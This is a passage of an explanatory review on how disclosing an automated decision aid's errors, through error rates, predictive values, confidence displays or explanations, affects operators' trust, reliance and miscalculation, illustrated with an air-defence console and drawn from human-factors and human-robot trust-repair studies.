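# How disclosing a system's errors affects operator trust, reliance and miscalculation in human-machine teams

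## Trust, reliance and error when people work with machines

Human-machine teaming is the use of automated or AI systems as partners of the people who oversee them. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) describe it as a partnership that pursues a shared objective through interaction and communication, and report its use in defence, healthcare and industry. In many such teams a person, the operator, can accept or reject the machine's output. Much of the research in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, concerns how operators make that choice when the machine is sometimes wrong.

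Error disclosure means telling operators how often, when or why a system fails, whether before, during or after use. It is part of transparency, the wider practice of showing a system's aims, reasoning, uncertainty and limits. Disclosure does not obviously help operators, because those who hear about errors might use the system more wisely or might stop using it.

An air-defence operator may have only seconds to judge whether an aircraft approaching a defended site is friendly or hostile. Suppose a decision aid (an automated or AI system that gives an operator a detection, classification or recommendation) has compared the aircraft's speed, height and identification signals with stored profiles and labelled it hostile. The aid is right most of the time. The operator has a little independent evidence, perhaps a civil flight schedule or a garbled radio reply, and no time to gather more. Accepting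 a wrong label can kill a friendly crew, as happened when US Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets over Iraq in 2003, but rejecting a correct label can do as much harm.

### Four outcomes

When the screen shows "hostile", the case can end in four ways.

| | Operator accepts the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct reliance: the crew engages a hostile aircraft | Under-reliance: a hostile aircraft gets through |
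| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: the crew fires on a friendly aircraft | Justified override: a friendly aircraft passes safely |

An operator relies on a system by acting on its output or leaving the task to it. The labels for the two bad outcomes follow *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these behaviours. Avoiding both requires selective reliance, which means accepting the output more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

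*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports how often participants accepted and rejected advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. They accepted right advice on 54.2% of all trials and rejected it on 20.8%. They accepted wrong advice on 15.3% and rejected it on 9.7%. They therefore responded correctly on 63.9% of trials, and would have reached 75% by accepting all the advice. They could tell good advice from bad only slightly, accepting about 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong. Changing the display did not fix this. Between two of the display conditions, acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, so participants were accepting more advice of both kinds. Their overall score improved because most of the advice was right, and anyone looking only at the score could have mistaken this for better judgment.

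Two well-known tendencies lead operators to rely on a system too much or too little. Automation bias is deferring to the system, and so following its wrong advice or missing what it failed to flag. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, call apparent over-reliance of this kind a recognised source of bad outcomes. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's advice even though it is the better guide. The same person can show both. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, write that people generally assume at first that automation is perfect, and that any mistake then quickly erodes their trust. They cite a study of a system that takes over a fighter aircraft to stop it hitting the ground, in which one pilot thought a single mistake would probably lead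 pilots to switch the system off.

One bad outcome is weak evidence of either tendency. An operator who accepts a system's wrong "hostile" classification may have reached the same conclusion from the radar picture alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) criticizes measures that count every agreement with a system as reliance on it for this reason.

### Misuse and disuse

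Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished four ways people deal with automation. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch it on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped. Abuse occurs when designers automate a function, and managers install it, without due regard for its effect on human performance. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

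*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work still builds on, collects examples from industry. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over as it flew the plane into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system steer the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, however, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

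Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse mostly to false alarms, which they often attributed to designers ignoring the base rate, meaning how common the dangerous condition is. Suppose, using invented figures for the air-defence console, that 20 of every 1,000 tracks are hostile, and that the aid flags 95% of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 5% of friendly ones. It will raise 19 true alarms and 49 false ones. The aid is right on 950 of the 1,000 tracks, or 95%, but only 28% of its alarms are real. An operator told only that the aid was "95% accurate" would find nearly three in four alarms false, and could reasonably conclude that the aid was broken or the figure dishonest.

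### How trust bears on reliance

Trust is an attitude, the operator's expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain and the operator has something to lose. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention may or may not lead to action. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it, because other factors matter at each step. An operator who is confident in their own skill may work manually despite trusting the aid somewhat, and an operator who trusts the aid fully may lack the time to engage it.

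Calibration is how closely an operator's trust or reliance matches the system's performance, though researchers score it in several ways. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They also describe two properties that matter for disclosure, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If jamming cuts the aid's accuracy from 95% to 60% and the operator's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments. An operator with highly specific trust might accept the aid's labels for airliners with working transponders but doubt its labels for small drones.

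Faults lower trust, but their predictability can matter more than their size. In experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large constant error did, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Disclosing an error can make it predictable, which is probably the simplest reason to expect disclosure to affect trust and reliance.

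Distrust also tends to persist, because an operator who distrusts a system uses it less, sees less of its performance and has fewer occasions to change their mind. The strength of this effect depends on the system. Operators can judge an automatic pump controller only when someone lets it run the pump, whereas they see the console's label whether or not they act on it. Distrust of the label should therefore be easier to correct, at least where the operator later learns what the aircraft was.

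Later evidence suggests that the link between trust and behaviour is weaker than the early literature assumed. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found a low average correlation across people. In experiments that raised the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence on it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators performed four simulated cockpit tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither their general propensity to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted how long they left it on. Whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable made no difference either. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link, but the result agrees with the larger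 review.

In contrast, Lee and See report an earlier time-series model of trust and reliance that accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on automation. The two findings may be compatible, because trust could track changes in one operator's reliance over time without predicting well which of two operators will rely more. Either way, a change on a trust questionnaire after disclosure is weak evidence that anyone's decisions have changed.

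### False alarms, misses and what operators do about them

A false alarm flags something that is not there, and a miss fails to flag something that is. They call for different responses. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two ways of responding to a warning system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in the narrow sense that alarm researchers give the word, is refraining from action while the system stays silent. An aid that often misses should make a sensible operator less willing to trust its silence, and one that often raises false alarms should make the operator slower to act on an alarm. (The vocabulary varies between studies. Ranes and colleagues use "compliance" for following a prompt to switch the automation on.)

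In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) separately varied the chance that an alarm is true and the chance that a silence is safe (28% and 99.9% in the console example). People's responses to alarms depended only on the first number, but their behavior during silence depended on both, even though the first is irrelevant there. An operator fed up with false alarms also starts double-checking tracks with no alarm.

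Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found the same spillover in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, an experiment that also involved error disclosure. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. Some worked alone, and others had an aid that announced when the gauge left its safe range. Over 80 trials, the aid either made no errors, gave 32 false alarms, or missed 32 of 40 real failures. The researchers told participants in advance whether the aid was imperfect and, if so, whether it would give false alarms or miss failures.

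Participants who were told that their aid was prone to misses went along with only 5% of its misses, though they also second-guessed 18% of its correct silences. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid also knew about its flaw, but they still agreed with 35% of its false alarms and detected failures less accurately than people with no aid. Even while the aid was silent, their tracking was worse than that of people with a perfect aid. The study can't show how much disclosure helped, because everyone who used an imperfect aid was told about its flaw. The groups were also small, with about eight students each.

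### Forms of error disclosure

"Telling operators about errors" covers several quite different messages. At the air-defence console they might look like this:

- An overall error rate: the aid mislabels 5% of tracks.
- The conditions of failure: the aid tends to label airliners hostile when they descend steeply and their transponder signal is weak.
- A confidence value for each case: the screen shows "hostile, 62%".
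- An explanation after an error: in the debrief, the operator learns that an outdated profile caused the wrong label.
- A general warning: the aid can make mistakes, so check its output.

An overall error rate is the same for every track, so it cannot show which label is wrong. It may change how often an operator accepts the system's labels, but it supports selective reliance only if the operator has other evidence to weigh against it. Descriptions of when the system fails and confidence values distinguish one case from another, if they are accurate and the operator has time to take them in. An explanation after an error helps later only if the operator recognises the same circumstances when they recur.

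Even a general warning may help. Lee and See cite an experiment by Wickens and colleagues in which pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft movements was not fully reliable divided their attention better between the display and the raw data. They also cite Montgomery and Sorkin, who used brightness to show how reliable each information source was and found that people gave the reliable ones more weight.

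Lee and See advise designers to show the automation's past performance and how performance depends on the situation, and to train operators in its expected reliability and the mechanisms behind it. Their aim is to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They warn that making information available will not achieve this unless it is presented in a way that suits how people form trust. Operators may also weigh official figures against what they hear from each other. Lee and See mention a study in which frequent false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the slowdown.

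### Misperception and miscalculation

In military settings, the concern includes the false beliefs and decisions that can follow from a wrong label. A misperception is a false belief about the situation, one's own system, or another side's actions or intentions. A miscalculation is a consequential decision, such as a strike or an interception, that rests on a misperception. For example, an operator who mistakes a descending airliner for an attacking jet has a misperception, and the crew makes a miscalculation if it fires because of that belief.

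Disclosing a system's errors directly affects only one of these beliefs, the operator's belief about their own system. It can lead the operator to doubt a label, look again and correct a false belief about the aircraft. It helps much less when the label is right but the operator misjudges intent, as when a crew correctly identifies a foreign military aircraft but mistakes a routine patrol for an attack.

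Researchers hold four main views on how much error disclosure achieves, even for operators at the console. The first is that operators who understand why a good aid sometimes errs will keep using it after an error. The second is that disclosure teaches operators when to rely on the aid, provided it is specific enough to identify the cases in which the aid fails. The third is that operators learn mainly by watching the aid succeed and fail, so what they are told matters less than experience. The fourth is that disclosure can do harm, either by leading operators to stop using an aid that outperforms them or by giving them more information than they can consider in a few seconds.

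## The view that explaining errors keeps operators using a good system

Operators who give up on a good aid after seeing it fail lose the correct labels it would have given them later. Researchers who favour explaining errors think that operators give up because they expect too much of the aid at the start, and that a short explanation of why it fails can keep them using it. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that psychologists at Cameron University in Oklahoma ran with the US Army Research Laboratory around 2000.

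### The expectation of a near-perfect machine

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment that measured what people expect of an aid before they use it. The researchers told students that they would look at 200 slides and decide whether each one showed a soldier. Half the students expected to see the answers of a computer routine, the "contrast detector", before giving their own, and the other half expected to see the previous participant's answers. The researchers told both groups that their aid was not perfect, then asked how many errors it would make. On average, the students predicted 14 errors for the machine and 46 for the person, an expected accuracy of about 93% and 77% respectively.

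So the students expected very few mistakes from the aid even after a general warning that it was imperfect. A detector that is right 90% of the time makes 20 errors in 200 slides, so even a good one would have disappointed them.

Other studies differ on how high people's expectations are at first. The 2001 report cites earlier work in which people began with a low opinion of automation. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) mentions newer experiments in which people trusted human-like and machine-like partners equally at first, or overestimated the human. Expectations probably depend on the machine and on what people have heard about it. The argument for explaining errors requires only that operators expect fewer errors than they later see.

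### The camouflaged-soldier studies

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues reported three studies on how experience changes that first impression. Students at Cameron University viewed slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and indicated, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present.

The 2001 report describes how the group ran this task in its earlier experiments. Each slide appeared for about three-quarters of a second, and about half contained one soldier, who was sometimes obvious and sometimes well hidden. The researchers described the contrast detector as a routine that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. It displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

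In one set of these earlier experiments, students gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it before seeing the detector's answer. After 200 slides, the researchers told some students how many errors they and the detector had made. Each student then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's on ten trials, which the researchers would draw at random. Each correct answer earned 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Among students who had learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. The report also cites an experiment by Moes and colleagues in which 67% of students ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

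The 2003 studies traced a similar loss of confidence and found something that prevented it. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After watching it make errors, they distrusted it, even when it was in fact reliable. Students who received an explanation of why the aid might err were the exception: they trusted it more and also relied on it more. The effect on reliance matters, because many later studies of explanations measured only attitudes. The explanation gave a reason why the aid might err at all, which is different from accounting for one particular mistake. (A routine that searches for human-like contrasts could, for example, take a shadow for a soldier.)

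It is doubtful how much of this applies to an air-defence console, because the order of events seems to matter a great deal. In a companion experiment in the 2001 report, students saw the detector's answer before giving their own. The detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Whatever its accuracy, students were more likely to err when the detector was wrong (probability 0.27) than when it was right (0.13). Having seen its advice first, they relied on it too much. The console also shows its label before the operator decides, so the bet over coupons is a poor model of a single engagement. The bet is more like a commander's decision about whether to switch the aid on for the watch.

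The students' own reasons also suggest that explaining errors could prevent only some of the disuse. In one experiment, 23% of participants said they made their choice because they trusted the aid less than themselves. Among students who learned that they and their aid had made about the same number of errors, 71% wrote that switching would not earn them more. Others, including 17% of those with an automated aid, felt that they ought to be paid for their own work. Explaining why the detector fails addresses the first reason but does little about the other two. The stakes were also small, since nobody could win more than $5.

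Operators do not always abandon a machine that fails. In an experiment by Lee and Moray, described in the 2001 report, participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of three subsystems by hand or automatically, and one subsystem failed periodically. Participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control within a session, even after a failure.

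### Why a stated cause might preserve trust

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed in 2001 that people decide whether to use an aid by comparing how reliable they think it is with how reliable they think they are. People tend to overrate their own ability, and many also overrate an aid before they use it. Seeing the aid make errors corrects their overestimate of the aid but not of themselves.

In a hypothetical case, an operator is right 80% of the time but believes the figure is 88%. The aid is right 90% of the time, but the operator expects 97%. After the aid makes a run of errors, the operator lowers their estimate of its accuracy to 85%, below their estimate of their own, and goes back to working by hand. Over 200 decisions, the operator makes 40 errors, compared with the 20 the aid would have made. If an explanation had kept the operator's estimate for the aid at 89%, the operator would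 have kept using it.

Attribution theory, the psychology of how people assign causes to events, suggests why explaining an error could keep an operator's estimate of the system from falling. According to *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, the theory holds that further information can change people's first judgment of a system after a bad outcome. If the console mislabels an airliner and nobody says why, the operator has some reason to doubt every label on the screen, since the whole system could be unsound. Once the operator knows that an outdated profile for one type of airliner caused the error, they can limit their doubt to that type and predict where the error will recur. This fits the finding in Lee and See's review that people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand.

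The kind of cause given for an error also affects how well an explanation repairs trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions while navigating. Its messages attributed this to the robot's integrity, its ability or something external, or gave no reason. Blaming something external repaired trust best, and blaming integrity repaired it least. That is consistent with the mechanism, since an external cause is weak evidence of how the robot will perform elsewhere. The finding also gives manufacturers an incentive to blame external causes.

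However, operators can't learn how often a system errs from an explanation of why it errs. "The detector can mistake shadows for soldiers" is true of a detector that does so once in 200 slides and of one that does so 60 times. An operator who hears this might reasonably worry less about each error, but would not learn whether the aid is better than they are.

### Repairing trust after an error

Researchers in human-robot interaction also study trust repair, which means attempts to restore trust after a failure has damaged it. Esterwood and Robert (2021), in *Do You Still Trust Me?*, tested four kinds of message. An apology expresses remorse, a denial rejects blame and usually points to an outside cause, an explanation gives the reasons for what happened, and a promise commits to doing better. Only an explanation clearly discloses the error, so comparing it with the others helps to show whether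 the information itself restores trust.

In *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021) compared the effects of explanations and expressions of regret on trust after a robot's error. In a setting that resembled a shooting game, 66 participants, mostly students at the University of Twente, had to return to a base camp quickly while short of ammunition and watching for enemies. A virtual robot advised them. They believed it was autonomous, but an experimenter controlled it from the next room. At one point the robot failed to detect an approaching enemy. It then sent a message containing an explanation, an expression of regret, both or neither. The researchers measured trust before the failure, after it and after the message.

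| Content of the message | Participants | Did trust recover significantly? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | No |
| Explanation only | 18 | No |
| Regret only | 16 | Yes |
| Explanation and regret | 18 | Yes, and more strongly |

This result fits poorly with the view that information preserves trust. An explanation alone did not significantly restore trust, but "I am sorry" did, even though it contains no information about when the robot will fail again. The groups were small enough that a modest effect of explanation could have gone undetected, and the explanation did strengthen the effect of regret. The robot was also a teammate in a dangerous situation, which may have made participants want an apology in a way that users of a contrast detector would not.

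*The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) similarly found that justifying a mistake, promising to do better and denying the mistake were all effective at repairing trust in a robot. If a denial can restore trust, restored trust is poor evidence that people understand the error. Results for denial vary, however, and *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which it sometimes did worse than no repair attempt. The 2025 experiment also tested two robot voices, and people trusted one more in the game but said in questionnaires that they preferred the other.

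With funding from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, Kox and colleagues later tested what happens when the true explanation is unwelcome. Participants in a simulated military mission followed a partner, either a virtual human or a robot, that led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The researchers repeatedly measured how participants judged the partner's ability, its benevolence (whether it seemed to have their interests at heart) and its integrity. Explaining the hazard as an error repaired all three judgments, while explaining it as a choice repaired only the judgment of ability. The results did not differ between human and robotic partners. Because every partner gave one of the two explanations, the study cannot show how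 either compares with giving no explanation.

The distinction between error and choice is less clear in a decision aid than in this experiment. A designer who sets the console to flag 95% of hostile aircraft accepts that it will also raise some false alarms. When the aid then labels an airliner hostile, "the system made an error" and "the designers chose to accept errors like this one" are both accurate. The second explanation is more informative, but if the result holds for decision aids, it would repair less trust. That could tempt a developer to give only the first.

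*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews work in which detailed, specific explanations restored trust better than generic acknowledgements. Research that Kox and colleagues cite suggests that an apology does little straight after a serious failure but helps when the person must next decide whether to trust the robot. For the console, that would favour showing the reason for an earlier error beside the next similar track rather than leaving it for the debrief.

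Apologies, explanations and promises also lose their power to restore trust in a robot's ability and integrity as failures accumulate, according to research reviewed in *WSM-Aware HRI*. A study cited in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* found that a robot that promises to improve and then fails again loses more trust than one that made no response to its failure. Designers can include such a promise in an explanation without meaning to. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compared messages from delivery robots that had made mistakes. One long explanation attributed the mistake to a smudged camera, reported that staff had cleaned the lens and added "so this won't happen again". A second wrong delivery would discredit both the promise and the explanation.

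A meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert pooled 22 studies that included a group whose robot made no attempt to repair trust, so that the effect of a repair message could be separated from the effect of time passing. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, summarises the result as showing that regaining trust is hard and that apologies do not always work. Findings from students also may not apply to soldiers. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, ran the same online house search with a civilian group and a military one. An artificial teammate gave wrong advice halfway through, and the two groups responded differently when the researchers varied whether it communicated uncertainty and whether it apologised.

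Taken together, the repair experiments support a weaker claim than the 2003 studies do. Explanations can help to restore trust, especially when they are specific and come with an apology, but the effect is unreliable and not unique to explanations. Displaying a system's reasoning does not guarantee trust either. In the study behind the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), confidence in a robot fell after a visible mistake even though the robot displayed its reasoning.

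### When the system does not deserve the trust

The main objection comes from the 2003 studies themselves, in which Dzindolet and colleagues found that knowing why the aid might err increased trust and reliance "even when the trust was unwarranted". An explanation that keeps people using a good aid can also do harm by keeping them using a bad one.

If an explanation keeps the invented operator from earlier, who is right 80% of the time, using an aid with 90% accuracy, it prevents 20 errors over 200 decisions. If it keeps the operator using an aid with 70% accuracy, it causes 20 extra errors. If explanations raise reliance on both aids equally, always giving them reduces errors overall only where the more accurate kind of aid is more common. An armed force that tests its systems thoroughly before fielding them might meet that condition in peacetime, but is less likely to meet it once an enemy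 starts jamming the sensors.

Users do not always lose trust in a poor system, even when nobody explains its errors. In experiments that the 2001 report reviews, people who performed two flight-simulation tasks by hand relied too heavily on automation to monitor a third, whether the automation was consistently right 87.5% of the time or only 56.25%. A reassuring explanation could have made this overreliance worse.

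Defenders of explanation can reply that people also die when operators under-use good systems. Parasuraman and Riley collected cases in which ignoring automated warnings led to disaster. At the air-defence console, the aid flags 19 of every 20 hostile aircraft. If a crew working alone would find only 16, switching the aid off lets three more through. The U.S. Army's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* argues that fast-reacting systems could help American forces keep pace with guerrilla opponents who have shorter chains of command, but only if soldiers trust the systems enough. Most people in the research it describes disregarded advice that was never wrong.

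The reply is sound within limits, but its supporters have sometimes overstated it. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested in 2001 that disuse might be the larger problem in combat, where the stakes make people work hard, and that misuse "may not exist at all". They pointed to interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned their automated systems off. Two years later, Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down two allied jets after their crews accepted wrong labels, so high stakes evidently do not prevent this kind of misuse.

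Operators can be given performance figures as well as an explanation, a possibility that both the objection and the reply overlook. In a further experiment cited in the 2001 report, Dzindolet and colleagues reduced disuse by showing students how much better the detector was performing than they were, after each slide, at the end of the 200 slides or both. The report also cites work by Bliss and colleagues in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness made people less inclined to ignore it after false alarms. Honest performance figures have an advantage over explanations because they favour the aid only when it is better than the operator. They do not eliminate disuse, however. In the coupon experiment, 81% of the students who had learned that the detector far outperformed them still bet on themselves. But if a unit gives its operators an explanation without these figures, they cannot check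 whether their trust is justified, and whether that trust leads to more correct decisions depends entirely on an accuracy rate they have not seen.

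## The view that specific error information teaches operators when to rely

Operators who are given only an aid's accuracy rate know how often to doubt its advice, but not when. Researchers who favour specific error information argue that disclosure improves decisions if it helps operators tell good advice from bad in each case.

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, argue that granularity and directness make error information useful. Granular information distinguishes one kind of case from another, for example by giving separate figures for when the system raises an alarm and when it does not. Operators can use direct information without having to estimate something else and combine the two. The accuracy figures that developers publish often lack one or both of these properties.

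### What "90% accurate" means at the console

Suppose that the air-defence aid catches 90% of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 10% of friendly ones, and that 50 of every 1,000 aircraft are hostile.

| | Hostile | Friendly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as hostile | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Labelled clear | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged aircraft are hostile, so a "hostile" flag is right 32% of the time. A "clear" label is right for 855 aircraft out of 860, or 99.4%. These two figures are the aid's predictive values. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for the flag from the rates alone:

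P(hostile | flag) = (0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 ÷ 0.14 = 0.32

A developer could truthfully call this aid 90% accurate in three senses: it flags 90% of hostile aircraft, clears 90% of friendly ones, and labels 900 of the 1,000 aircraft correctly. None of these figures is the chance that a flagged aircraft is hostile. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to whether the aid is worth having, because a rule that called every aircraft friendly would be right 95% of the time but never find an attacker.

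Misreading the figure can reverse a decision. Suppose a flagged aircraft sends a garbled radio reply, which friendly crews send three times as often as hostile ones, and the aid's errors are unrelated to radio replies. Given the flag alone, the odds that the aircraft is hostile are 45 to 95. After the reply, they fall to 15 to 95, a 14% chance. An operator who thought nine in ten flags were real would start from odds of 9 to 1 and, after the same reply, would still put the chance at 75%.

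Ignoring a flag because two-thirds of flags are false would also be a mistake. The odds that an aircraft is friendly are 19 to 1 before the aid labels it, and about 2 to 1 once the aid flags it. That change is ample reason to check the aircraft again, but not to fire on it.

One weakness of predictive values is that they change with the base rate. If half of all aircraft were hostile, as might happen in a raid, 90% of this aid's flags would be real. On a quiet watch with 5 hostile aircraft in 1,000, only 4% would be real. The detection rate could stay at 90% in both cases, and testers can measure it without knowing how many hostile aircraft an operator will meet. Detection rates are therefore convenient to publish, but operators must then estimate the base rate and apply Bayes' rule themselves, which people do badly even without time pressure.

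### Which figures to give the operator

Du and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. Sixty university students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair while looking for a person in four photographs from simulated drones. They could see only one task at a time, and each switch took half a second. An automated detector sounded an alarm when it detected a threat, and participants could act on its output without checking it or switch displays to check. Each participant did 50 ten-second trials with a detector that was right 74% of the time and 50 with one that was right 90% of the time.

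One group learned the detector's overall accuracy. Another learned its predictive values, and a third learned its hit rate (the share of threats that set off the alarm) and its correct rejection rate (the share of threat-free trials without an alarm). All three groups' figures described the same detectors. The table gives the results for the less accurate detector.

| Figures that participants received | Reported a threat after an alarm without checking | Left a silence unchecked | Mean score per trial, out of 15 |
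|---|---|---|---|
| Right 74% of the time | 32% | 47% | 10.6 |
| 54% of alarms real, 92% of silences safe | 18% | 84% | 11.0 |
| Alarm for 87% of threats, silence for 69% of threat-free trials | 33% | 38% | 9.9 |

Nearly half of this detector's alarms were false, but its silence was usually safe, so participants had good reason to treat the two differently. Those who knew the predictive values accepted silence 66 percentage points more often than alarms, compared with 15 points in the group given overall accuracy and 5 points in the group given hit and correct rejection rates. The difference between groups was statistically significant for responses to silence but not for responses to alarms.

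Du and colleagues judged participants by how closely their behaviour matched the predictive values, so leaving 84% of silences unchecked counted as nearly ideal when 92% were safe. That standard is doubtful because, if every silence looks alike, checking 8% of them at random will find only about 8% of the misses. An operator should check either nearly all of them or nearly none, depending on how serious a miss is. The scores are firmer evidence, and across both detectors the group given hit and correct rejection rates scored significantly worse than each of the others.

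The gain came from the tracking task. All three groups detected threats about equally well, but people who checked less often when the system's silence could be trusted had more time for the joystick. The figures also made no significant difference to trust. A trust questionnaire alone, or detection accuracy alone, would not have shown that the form of disclosure mattered.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that error information has to be detailed. Participants who received the system's overall accuracy, which is the same for every trial, scored about as well as those who received predictive values. Du and colleagues also describe an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants used target-recognition systems on four drones. Those who knew the systems' overall rate of correct identification adopted a better strategy and performed better. A crude figure that operators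 can use directly may therefore help them more than a detailed one they have to convert. In an earlier study, Bagheri and Jamieson gave participants a hit rate, telling them that an automated monitor caught "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of faults, and found no clear benefit. However, every group in Du and colleagues' experiment received some figures, so the results cannot show how much any of them improves on giving operators no error information.

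### Telling friend from foe

Experiments for the Canadian military compared disclosure with no disclosure for a rifle-mounted identification aid, which Bryant (2009) describes in *Combat Identification (15au)*. The rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. In the experimental version, a reply always meant that the target was a friend. If no reply came, the aid marked the target "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder. Only the "unknown" output was therefore uncertain.

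Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) told half their participants how likely an "unknown" target was to be an enemy. Bryant reports that participants had difficulty working out the aid's reliability, and that those who learned its true reliability trusted the aid and relied on it appropriately. Participants' trust was related to both their beliefs about the aid's reliability and their reliance on it, but those beliefs were only weakly related to reliance.

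"Appropriately" has a precise meaning here, which comes from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone distinguishes enemies from friends, from response bias, which is how readily they call a target an enemy. For any label, it also gives the best threshold for firing. The other evidence should be more likely to come from an enemy than from a friend by at least this factor:

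(chance of a friend ÷ chance of an enemy) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

If the two costs are equal, an operator at the invented air-defence console with no aid should require a factor of 19. The factor falls to 2.1 after a "hostile" flag and rises to 171 after a "clear" label. If shooting a friend is ten times as costly, all three factors are ten times as high. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains how to measure behaviour with such thresholds. An operator who applies the same threshold after either label is ignoring the aid. Comparing an operator's thresholds with the best ones shows whether they rely on the aid too much or too little. The Canadian researchers used a similar comparison, which avoids counting every agreement with the aid as reliance.

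Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then varied how the soldier saw the reliability figure. They compared a pie chart with a random mesh, a graphic that degraded as reliability fell, and showed each either together with the aid's identification or apart from it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the reliability display and the identification appeared together, and they distinguished friends from enemies better with the mesh than with the pie chart.

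*Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty* (2025) also found that placement matters. People used likelihood cues effectively only when the display combined them with the raw information. Where a display cannot do this, the researchers recommend plain yes-or-no cues. For the air-defence console, this suggests marking confidence on the aircraft's own symbol rather than in a side panel. Good placement may not be enough, though. Du and colleagues cite an experiment by Fletcher and colleagues in which rings on a sonar display showed how likely each return was to be a target, but people became no better at separating targets from noise.

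### Confidence that changes from case to case

Predictive values divide an aid's output into two groups, flags and clear labels. A confidence value for each case divides it more finely, so it should better support selective reliance. The best-known evidence comes from *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), which studied how pilots handled ice on an aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural network that detected icing and advised on it. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, and the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence in its advice.

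The pilots who saw the system's changing confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the participants were professionals and the study measured loss of control of the aircraft rather than attitudes toward the system.

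*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which seeing an automated aid's confidence made people's decisions neither more accurate nor faster, on average. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. An aid called the Recommender suggested one and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, having learned that these ratings meant it was right 90% and 60% of the time. The rest saw no confidence rating.

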